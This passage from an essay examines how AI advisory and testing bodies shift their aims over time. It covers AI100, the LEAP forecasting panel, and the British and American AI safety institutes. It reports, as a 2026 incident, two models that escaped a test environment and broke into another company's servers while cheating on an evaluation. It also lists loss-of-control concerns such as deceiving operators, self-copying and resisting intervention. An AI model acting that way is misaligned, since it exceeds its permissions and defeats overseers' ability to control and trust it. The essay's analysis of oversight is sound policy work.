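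Leaving out a closed body can make a surviving one look as if it drifted. New Zealand's Planning Council had worked mostly on economic and social policy, but in 1982 it took over some of the Commission's functions, a decision that a minister announced publicly. In 1987 the Council published a large study of the country after a nuclear war. A reader who knew only the Council's own reports might think it had drifted from economic advice into the study of catastrophes.

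A fairer count would start with every advisory body founded in a given period, such as the 1970s, and follow each one until it closed or the study ended. Bodies that closed without drifting would count as steady only for the years they existed, since nobody can know what they would have done later. OTA would provide 23 years of evidence and New Zealand's Commission fewer than six.

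## Standing panels that forecast AI: the One Hundred Year Study and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) began at Stanford University in 2014, and its founders want it to last at least a century. It convenes a new panel of experts about every five years, and its three reports so far came out in 2016, 2021 and November 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in 2025 with a term of only three years, but it collects numerical forecasts every month. Governments founded the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, but not AI100 or LEAP.

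Drift should be easier to see in both projects because AI100's panels have answered the same list of questions since 2021, and LEAP can compare its forecasts with what happens.

### How AI100 works

AI100 grew out of a panel that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research convened in 2008, when he was president of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, to consider the field's long-term effects. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, recall that he wanted the panel to consider opportunities as well as problems, and what researchers could do early on to improve the outcome. According to AI100, the questions proved too large for one study. Horvitz then proposed a hundred-year programme and explained its aims and his reasons for choosing Stanford in a founding memo.

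An endowment funds the One Hundred Year Study, so no legislature can end it by cutting its funding, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment. A standing committee with rotating members writes each panel's instructions (its "charge") and recruits the chair. The panel then writes the report.

The committee expected to have several years to prepare the first report, but within months it saw that AI was entering daily life too quickly to wait that long and shortened the schedule. Barbara Grosz, the committee's first chair, and Peter Stone, who chaired the first panel, admit that the hurry left the 17-member panel less varied in field and geography than they had wanted.

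Five years is a long time between reports on AI, so after its first report AI100 also started the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on research, technical progress and social effects. The first edition appeared in December 2017. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) names Yoav Shoham, a member of AI100's original standing committee, as the Index's founding director. The Index is now an independent initiative at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), but it stayed connected to AI100, whose standing committee used it when writing the charge for the second panel.

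### Three panels in ten years

The first charge gave the panel a planning aim, which was to identify advances that might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030 and to specify the research, policies and laws needed to bring them about. The charge also covered ethical problems and ways to steer AI to benefit society. Most members were AI researchers, and a few were scholars of law, politics and economics.

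AI100's first panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). It thought a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. It did worry about privacy, lost jobs and biased policing software, and it wanted the benefits of AI to reach everyone. Unusually, it also wanted to protect AI research. It argued that if people approached AI mainly with fear, they would slow the technology down or drive it underground, which would hinder work on safety too.

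For the second report, the standing committee grew from seven members to thirteen, adding people from ethics and the social sciences. It then held two workshops, one on using AI to predict human behaviour in settings such as lending and one on AI in care work. The new charge, "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions", covered the whole world. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, chaired a panel that included a sociologist, a philosopher and a psychologist.

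This charge also introduced the twelve standing questions. Horvitz had remarked that it takes at least two points to define a line, and the committee hoped that later panels would answer the same questions. They include questions about AI's most promising opportunities and most pressing dangers, as well as general AI, government, work and inequality.

AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) is more worried in tone. The panel named "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can cure every ill, as one of the most pressing dangers. It also described biased decisions that people accept as objective, and disinformation that could threaten democracy. But according to World Economic Forum (2021) coverage, the panel still considered fears of superintelligent machines premature and was more concerned about incompetent ones.

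The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026 under Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. It covers twelve standing questions and two "deep dives" on other topics (Stanford HAI, *AI100*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the report's twelve main findings. By a rough count, eight of them concern problems, such as cyberattacks, faked recordings, the concentration of AI in a few American and Chinese hands, or the public's lack of a say. These are findings rather than recommendations, so they do not count as guarding aims, but they show what the panel focused on.

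| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Peter Stone | Michael Littman | Michael Wooldridge |
| Scope | A North American city by 2030 | Everyday life worldwide | Everyday life, science, war and the economy |
| Main dangers | Lost jobs, loss of privacy, bias, public fear of AI | Misplaced faith in AI, bias, disinformation | Cyberattacks, military use, faked media, risks "once seen as pure science fiction" |
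| Work | AI will replace tasks before jobs | No large economic effects yet | Disputed evidence, with young workers most exposed |
| Current methods | Each application needs years of specialised work | The dominance of deep learning may be ending | Scaling is running short of data and computing power |

### Is the growing concern drift?

Most of the change between the first two reports happened openly. The standing committee published its new charge, explained why it had added members, and asked directly about dangers. This was redirection, in the sense used for the older bodies. Some of the remaining change came from having new authors, since only one person, the roboticist Julie Shah, sat on both panels.

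Shah also led a set of notes in which the second panel commented on the first report almost page by page. None of the older bodies is known to have left such a record. The notes describe harms that were hypothetical in 2016 and had since become real, including mass invasions of privacy by governments and companies. They also show a change in attitude to regulation, with the second panel giving "considerably less focus to removing impediments" and more support to oversight and restrictions.

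That comparison is a little unfair to the first panel. The impediments in its executive summary were to research on fairness, security, privacy and AI's effects on society, which the second panel also cared about. But the first panel also wanted to remove "overbearing" rules in healthcare and warned that badly informed regulation would be a tragic mistake. So attitudes did change between the panels, though the notes make the change look larger than it was.

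The panels' concern about work did not simply grow. In 2021 the second panel decided that the first panel's fears of widespread disruption had been premature. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises newer evidence from the 2026 report. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people the same age in less exposed work. But a study by the AI company Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in these occupations without extra unemployment, and Danish data showed no effect on pay or hours. A body that was only becoming more fearful would probably not have relaxed about jobs in 2021 and then presented such mixed evidence five years later.

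Some of the change between 2016 and 2021 is harder to explain by evidence. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), Littman described the report as reflecting a shift in public conversation from excitement to concern. In one of its notes, the panel wrote that its members were still as optimistic as their predecessors about AI's benefits, but that society's wider worries about inequality and discrimination had coloured concerns about AI. If the panel became gloomier because the public had, and not because it learned something about AI or chose to change its outlook, this part of the change could be drift. It is probably small, because the panel could also point to specific harms.

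The concern in the 2026 report is easier to justify. In July 2026, according to Infobae's account, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to cheat on an evaluation, and nobody had told them to break in. Grosz and Stone had written in 2018 that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". A panel that still held the first panel's view of the risks after such an incident would have needed to explain why.

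The panels have done worse at judging how far their own field's methods would go. In 2021 the second panel thought general methods such as deep learning, in which networks learn from large amounts of data, were running into limits of data and computing power. It expected researchers to go back to designing more parts of their systems by hand. Over the next five years, scaling up these networks produced most of the major advances in generative AI. Wooldridge's panel asked why insiders had underestimated this, which is a good sign of learning. It expects progress to shift towards reasoning and more computation at the time a model answers, rather than back to design by hand. But it also concluded that scaling is running into limits of data and computing power, the same obstacles that the 2021 panel had been too pessimistic about.

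### What the standing questions can show

Fixed questions prevent one of the errors in the invented counting example, where a panel seemed to harden its views when it had only changed topics. If every AI100 panel has to write about opportunities, dangers and work, a reader can compare the panels' answers on each topic separately.

But the questions also hide some kinds of change. One of the twelve is about dangers, so every report will have a chapter on dangers however worried the panel is, and counting chapters would not measure that worry. The two extra topics in each report are more informative because the committee or panel chooses them anew each time.

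The series also started too late to cover AI100's clearest change of tone. The 2016 panel had no standing questions, so only the 2021 and 2026 reports can be compared this way. The answers are essays, which makes them hard to score. The 2021 panel wrote that the field was "still far" from fully general AI but gave no date or probability, so nobody can measure exactly how accurate it was.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

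LEAP's forecasters do give dates and probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, recruits leading AI scientists, people in industry and policy researchers for the panel. It also surveys superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and members of the public. When LEAP launched, the institute described a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute calls each round of questions a wave.

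A panel that questions the same people repeatedly can show who changed their mind, and perhaps whether they did so in response to evidence. This is hard to tell from ordinary surveys of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites two as an example. A 2018 paper reported a median date of 2061 for very advanced AI, and a 2023 survey gave 2047. The researchers may have learned from recent progress, or they may have followed forecasters' long habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years in the future, since 2047 was 24 years away.

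*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the panel's first results, in which most forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that heads of AI companies were predicting. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Zvi's *AI #196* reported that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

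The experts were right to think this more likely than not, but it happened much sooner than most of them can have expected. If the chance were the same in each of the 15 years to 2040, a 60% total would mean about 6% a year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)). Anyone who expected AI to improve over time would have given the first year an even lower chance. A single result can't show that the whole panel is too cautious, but it is some evidence against the suspicion that a panel of AI experts would exaggerate what AI can do.

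LEAP's eighth wave, in June 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the first wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panelists again forecast AI's effect on human society by 2040. They also predicted when general AI would arrive and what might speed it up or block it. LEAP now has two answers to the same question, about a year apart, which only just meets Horvitz's minimum for drawing a line.

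### How scores could reveal drift

Suppose a panel forecasts 100 possible AI accidents each year and gives each one the same probability, 20% in the first year and 40% in the fifth. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes can show whether the panel learned something or only became more frightened. The figures below are invented.

| | Forecast | Accidents that happened | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
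| First year | 20% | 20 of 100 | None | 0.16 |
| Fifth year, if only the panel's mood changed | 40% | 20 of 100 | 20 points | 0.20 |
| Fifth year, if accidents became more common | 40% | 40 of 100 | None | 0.24 |

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. In this case, the panel that learned gets a worse score than the panel that drifted, because events with a 40% chance are harder to predict than events with a 20% chance. A better way to detect drift is to check whether the gap between the average forecast and how often the events happened grows in one direction over the years.

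LEAP also asks panelists to explain their forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. Like an older commission's minutes, the explanations could show why the panel's views changed. It looks like learning if a panelist raises a forecast and cites a test published the month before, but it may be drift if many panelists raise their forecasts without citing anything new.

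### What scores miss

Because a forecast records what someone believes, it may miss drift in what a body wants. Two panelists can agree on a 30% chance of mass unemployment and want opposite policies. LEAP makes no recommendations, so its forecasts cannot show a shift in its aims from planning to guarding. Such a shift would more likely appear in the choice of questions.

The institute makes that choice, and the forecasts can be accurate even if the choice isn't neutral. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the fourth wave was built around one mechanism, the possibility that AI will speed up AI research and cause an explosion in capabilities. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 to create the panel under its programme on risks from advanced AI, according to its *Forecasting Research Institute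 AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. There is no evidence that the funder influences the questions, and the grant also covers forecasts of AI's adoption and economic effects. But if the institute gradually asked more about disasters and less about medicine, the panel's published results would look gloomier even if every member answered as before.

People who leave can have the same effect. If half of a panel of 300 experts give an event a 60% chance and half give it 20%, their average is 40%. If 50 of those who said 20% drop out, the average rises to 44%, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a serious risk for LEAP, because Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts. Comparing only people who answered both times avoids this problem, though those who stay may still differ from those who left.

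Some questions also have no clear outcome, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid". For one of these, the institute asked panelists to predict how people would later judge it. Readers noticed that the institute had misreported what the answers meant, and the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that it then corrected both the post and its report. The institute handled the error well, but this type of question is a poor test for drift. If a panel's later opinion decides which forecast was right, a panel that has drifted will judge its own forecasts by standards that have also drifted.

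Questions with exact outcomes have the opposite problem, because they favour whatever is easy to measure. The eighth wave included forecasts for a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The benchmark measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that AI manages much shorter tasks in everyday work, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, LEAP's experts could predict METR's next result perfectly and still mislead a government about how soon AI will be able to do its officials' jobs.

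## The British and American AI safety institutes

Ministers decide what the British and American AI safety institutes are for, so the institutes have less freedom than the organisations behind AI100 and LEAP, which choose their own questions. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Biden administration created an American one with the same name. Both test advanced AI models, and neither still has "safety" in its name. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026.

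Andersson thinks the Commission on the Year 2000 turned from planning to guarding. Neither institute could make that change, because governments founded both to guard against harms. But a body founded for that purpose can still change which harms it guards against and whom it protects.

### Britain's taskforce and its successor

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 and gave an initial £100 million. Ministers first called it the AI Foundation Model Taskforce and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. ("Frontier" models are the most advanced ones.) Besides testing models for dangers, the taskforce had two planning aims, which were to find new uses for AI in public services and to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities.

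When the taskforce became an institute, the government kept the two planning aims in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). The institute therefore began as an almost purely guarding body. This was a redirection because ministers split the taskforce's work openly.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advanced quickly or in ways that nobody expected. It would test advanced systems, do research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The tests would cover four areas:

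- **Misuse:** whether a system could help people commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** bias, discrimination, manipulation, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.
- **Safeguards:** how easily an attacker could break a system's protections or steal the model.
- **Loss of control:** whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

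The institute was not a regulator. It would not declare any system safe, and it had no say over whether a company released one. Its access to unreleased models depended on promises the companies had made to the taskforce. The government meant the institute to last, and offered to fund it at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money.

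This remit left plenty of room for drift. Under the founding paper, the institute could adjust its activities within its mission, and its areas of testing were expected to expand. Almost any work on advanced AI could help to "minimise surprise", so the institute's work could have changed substantially without anyone amending the paper.

### The renaming of February 2025

By 2025 a Labour government had replaced the Conservative one that founded the institute. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government promised that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

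Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. The table compares the founding paper with the press release and the letter.

| | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | One of four areas of testing | The main focus |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of another area of testing | Left to the department |
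| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | Also fraud and child sexual abuse, with a team of its own |
| Loss of control | One of four areas of testing | Kept in the letter, absent from the press release |
| Whom the institute protects | "The UK and humanity" | British citizens and those of allies |

Two of these changes are smaller than they look. The founding paper had never given the institute work on freedom of speech, so ministers were ruling out something it had not been asked to do, unless they meant its work on disinformation. Kyle also told Onwurah that he had instructed the institute to test models wherever they came from, whether open (anyone can download them) or closed (the developer controls access). The founding paper already covered both kinds.

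The word "security" had also changed meaning. In 2023 "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from theft and attack. Kyle used it to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI. Loss of control fits neither meaning well, and a reader of the press release could easily have concluded that the government had dropped it. But the letter kept loss of control in scope, citing a warning in the International AI Safety Report that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

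Kyle gave several reasons for the change. He said that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous eighteen months, and that the public expected an institute like this to deal with such matters. His department was already working on bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. He also wanted people to trust AI enough to use it, so that the economy would grow. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but argued that Britain could not get the benefits of AI without reducing its risks.

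The increase in dangerous capabilities is a good reason to do more work on weapons, and the change would be a case of learning if that increase had caused all of it. But the increase doesn't show whether bias had become less of a problem, and Kyle's decision to leave bias to other programmes better explains its exclusion. Both the exclusion of bias and the new criminal misuse team were therefore redirection, which the evidence about capabilities made easier to justify.

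### Did only the name change?

The government also maintained that very little had changed. In the press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on".

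If Hogarth was right and the institute had worked only on security, it had already drifted by the time Kyle renamed it. Its founding paper made societal impacts one of four areas of testing, so the institute would have been ignoring part of its remit, and the announcement would only have made this official.

The AI Safety Institute's early staffing suggests that it did not entirely ignore societal impacts. Early in 2024 it reported that it had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had also recruited Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts, which was a considerable commitment for such a small organisation.

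Critics thought the new name narrowed the institute's job. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* argued that "safety" also covers misinformation from chatbots and the wider effects of AI on society. This fits the 2023 paper, which defined safety to include psychological, social and economic harms. But "pivot to cybersecurity" is an exaggeration, since the new remit also included chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child abuse.

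Some work on societal impacts survived. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website featured a large experimental study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. The founding paper had listed persuasion under both misuse and societal impacts, so the study would have suited the institute under either name. The site also featured a comparison of models' hacking abilities, which found that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Two featured studies are too few to tell how the institute divides its time.

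The renaming probably removed a part of the remit that the institute had begun to work on but had not made its main focus. Kyle's claim that the work would not change is hard to reconcile with an announcement that introduced a new team and excluded a subject.

### The British institute in 2026

Loss of control, which the press release had left out, was one of the institute's main concerns by late 2026. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although they remained highly uncertain. They also wrote that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

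The institute based its concern on its ongoing measurements of the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete without help. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute found that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five. Doubling every eight months means growth by a factor of 2.8 a year (2^(12/8)), while doubling every five months means a factor of 5.3. The strongest models since February have improved even faster.

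Another result came out two days after the letter. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of computation, although the institute had expected the test to last for several months. OpenAI pointed out that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

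This is a strong example of learning, because the institute had studied the subject since 2023, the evidence came before the warning, and the directors stated how unsure they were. But an institute learns mostly about what it measures, and since 2025 this one has had little reason to measure bias. If AI systems had become more discriminatory in that time, it would have been less likely to notice. A minister's choice of subjects can therefore influence what a body later learns, even if all its findings are correct.

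The mission statement also changed. On its government page, the AI Safety Institute used to describe its mission in the founding words about surprise to "the UK and humanity". The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says it also develops and tests ways to reduce them. Neither the press release of February 2025 nor Kyle's letter mentioned a new mission statement. This change is the best candidate for drift in the British record, but a weak one, because Kyle had already written that the institute would build up evidence for policymakers.

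In July 2026 Burnham's new government abolished the technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) also reported the creation of a separate AI taskforce to find opportunities for growth. As in 2023, the government made one body responsible for planning how to benefit from AI and another for protecting against its risks. At the end of November the institute's website still placed it in the abolished department, so such sites are unreliable for dating changes.

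The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the institute would also receive an additional £120 million in the October 2026 budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £40 million for a separate body, the National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. That work is close to the institute's research on loss of control, and the two bodies may find it difficult to divide.

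### The American institute's new tasks

The American institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's original job as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that he would turn the institute into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" center. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* attributed the plan to the president's direction, so this was clearly redirection. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the center's tests would concentrate on "demonstrable risks,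 such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for malign foreign influence in AI systems from hostile countries.

The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks. A model's ability to help with a chemical weapon can be tested now, but in 2025 many people still regarded loss of control as speculative. The British government kept loss of control in scope at that time, while the American list of examples did not mention it. The word also allows the list to grow. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in 2026, it became much easier to argue that loss of control is a demonstrable risk.

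People disagreed about how much the American renaming mattered. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw it as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name.

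Both are partly right. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks in the center's current remit. The table classifies them by my judgement, and another reader might sort some of them differently.

| Task | Kind of aim | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Develop guidelines for secure systems and help industry write voluntary standards | Guarding | Developers and users |
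| Test models for risks to national security, under voluntary agreements | Guarding | The American public |
| Compare American and foreign systems and follow international competition | Could serve either | The government |
| Look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Guarding | American users |
| Coordinate testing with defence, intelligence and other agencies | Could serve either | The government |
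| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards | Guarding and planning | American companies |

Most of the remit still concerns protection, which supports MacKenzie. But the last task, resisting foreign regulation, is a striking addition for a body that began by studying the dangers of AI. It counts as a guarding aim under the definition used for the older bodies, because it tries to prevent a change that the government considers undesirable. That change is now a law that might restrain AI companies, so the center is protecting the companies. A simple count of guarding aims would not show this shift.

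The 2026 name change had no such significance. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, according to Space.com's article *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so a system could be called "super intelligent" without gaining any new ability. The center's remit still contains the 2025 wording on demonstrable risks and foreign influence, with "SI" in place of "AI". The consortium of outside organisations that works with the center had already been renamed in May 2026, but that alone is no better evidence that its aims changed.

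### What the center publishes and who directs it

One of the center's projects, a partnership with the company Scale AI, has continued through two changes of the center's name. The center announced it in February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, and the first result came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the result as a set of 600 chemistry questions, written to show how much a model could help a novice with knowledge that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous.

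That is the kind of work the original institute might have done, but the center's capacity for more of it is doubtful. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a report from November 2026, puts the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

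AP also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, because on 24 November the center asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring the extra help that AI gives people, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It is harder to dismiss AP's narrower point that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. However, the center's official page features an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. If the center publishes its findings on Chinese models but withholds those on American ones, the public learns less about the systems it uses most. One assessment is not enough to establish that this is the center's policy.

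The lines of authority have changed too. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

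Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress the American center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The British institute also moved closer to the head of government in 2026. Its directors then sent the prime minister a letter about the limits of AI safety, which he quoted to a parliamentary committee. Being close to power does not necessarily silence an institute, but outsiders can read what the British directors wrote because the government published their letter. They would need similar access to the American center's findings to judge whether anyone has softened them.

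The move to the White House is probably redirection, since officials evidently decided on it, but the arrangement AP describes is informal and the government has not published any new instructions. The missing safety reports are harder to classify. Somebody may have ordered the center to stop, or a center without a permanent director may simply have failed to publish them, which would be drift. Internal letters about the reports could settle the question, but none are public.

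### Access to models before release

American companies already let the government test some models before release. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI had done so since 2024, and many other leading companies agreed to do so in May 2026. The center ran the tests under voluntary agreements.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that planned a larger system. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The agencies would then design a framework under which a developer could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered. The government would get access to covered models up to 30 days before release.

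The order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, still considered it a better basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, because a government test could show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Just Security attached less importance to the disclaimer, since the president could not have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

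The word "voluntary" soon became doubtful. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. A report from Amazon about a way around a model's safeguards apparently prompted it. The department took this action, its most drastic against an AI model, without relying on any formal testing process, even though it houses the center that exists to do such testing.

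The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also describes the result as licensing in practice. A company that has seen the government remove a competitor's product has a strong reason to volunteer. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

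CNA reports that the center "plays a role" in the framework for testing models before deployment, but does not explain what the role is. The published documents suggest a supporting one. The order assigned the classified test to national security agencies, while the center's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. The center can contribute its agreements with companies and its testing experience, but no public document gives it the power to decide whether a model is covered or when a company may release it.

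Other parts of the government could take over more of the work. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI, including on cybersecurity and biosecurity. Leading companies have separately signed voluntary commitments on testing and outside audits. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* says nobody knows which agency is supposed to check whether the companies keep these commitments.

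The framework gives officials more influence over a model's release than they had under the old agreements, but the test described in the order measures only cyber capabilities. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security gives less priority to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The British government similarly removed bias from its institute's remit, although it named other programmes to deal with it.

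### Whose risks count

The two institutes' remits now differ more in whom they protect than in the threats they cover, since both include cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The British institute's official mission no longer mentions humanity, but its work still reaches well beyond Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The American center, by contrast, has explicit instructions to serve American interests abroad.

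These aims conflicted in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies could comply because the institute has no legal power to demand a model. It got its access back after 17 days.

Nobody in Britain had changed the institute's remit, budget or rules. Access had been voluntary since 2023, but that rule had a different effect once a foreign government began telling the companies when to grant access. This is drift in Hacker's strict sense. The episode was short, but the weakness remains, and removing it would take a new British law.

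Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They propose, among other things, that it help build a British industry of companies that test AI systems, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. They acknowledge that this work would go beyond the institute's current remit and require "a conscious political decision". It would also give the institute a planning aim again, three years after ministers separated the safety work from the promotion of British AI.

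## International scientific panels on AI

The British AI Security Institute houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a roughly yearly review of research on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the report. In 2026 he also became co-chair of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The UN panel covers AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks.

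### Who writes the safety report and who decides

The report began at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that the countries present would support a review with a "narrowly defined scope", limited to the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. Britain chose Bengio to lead it. He would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

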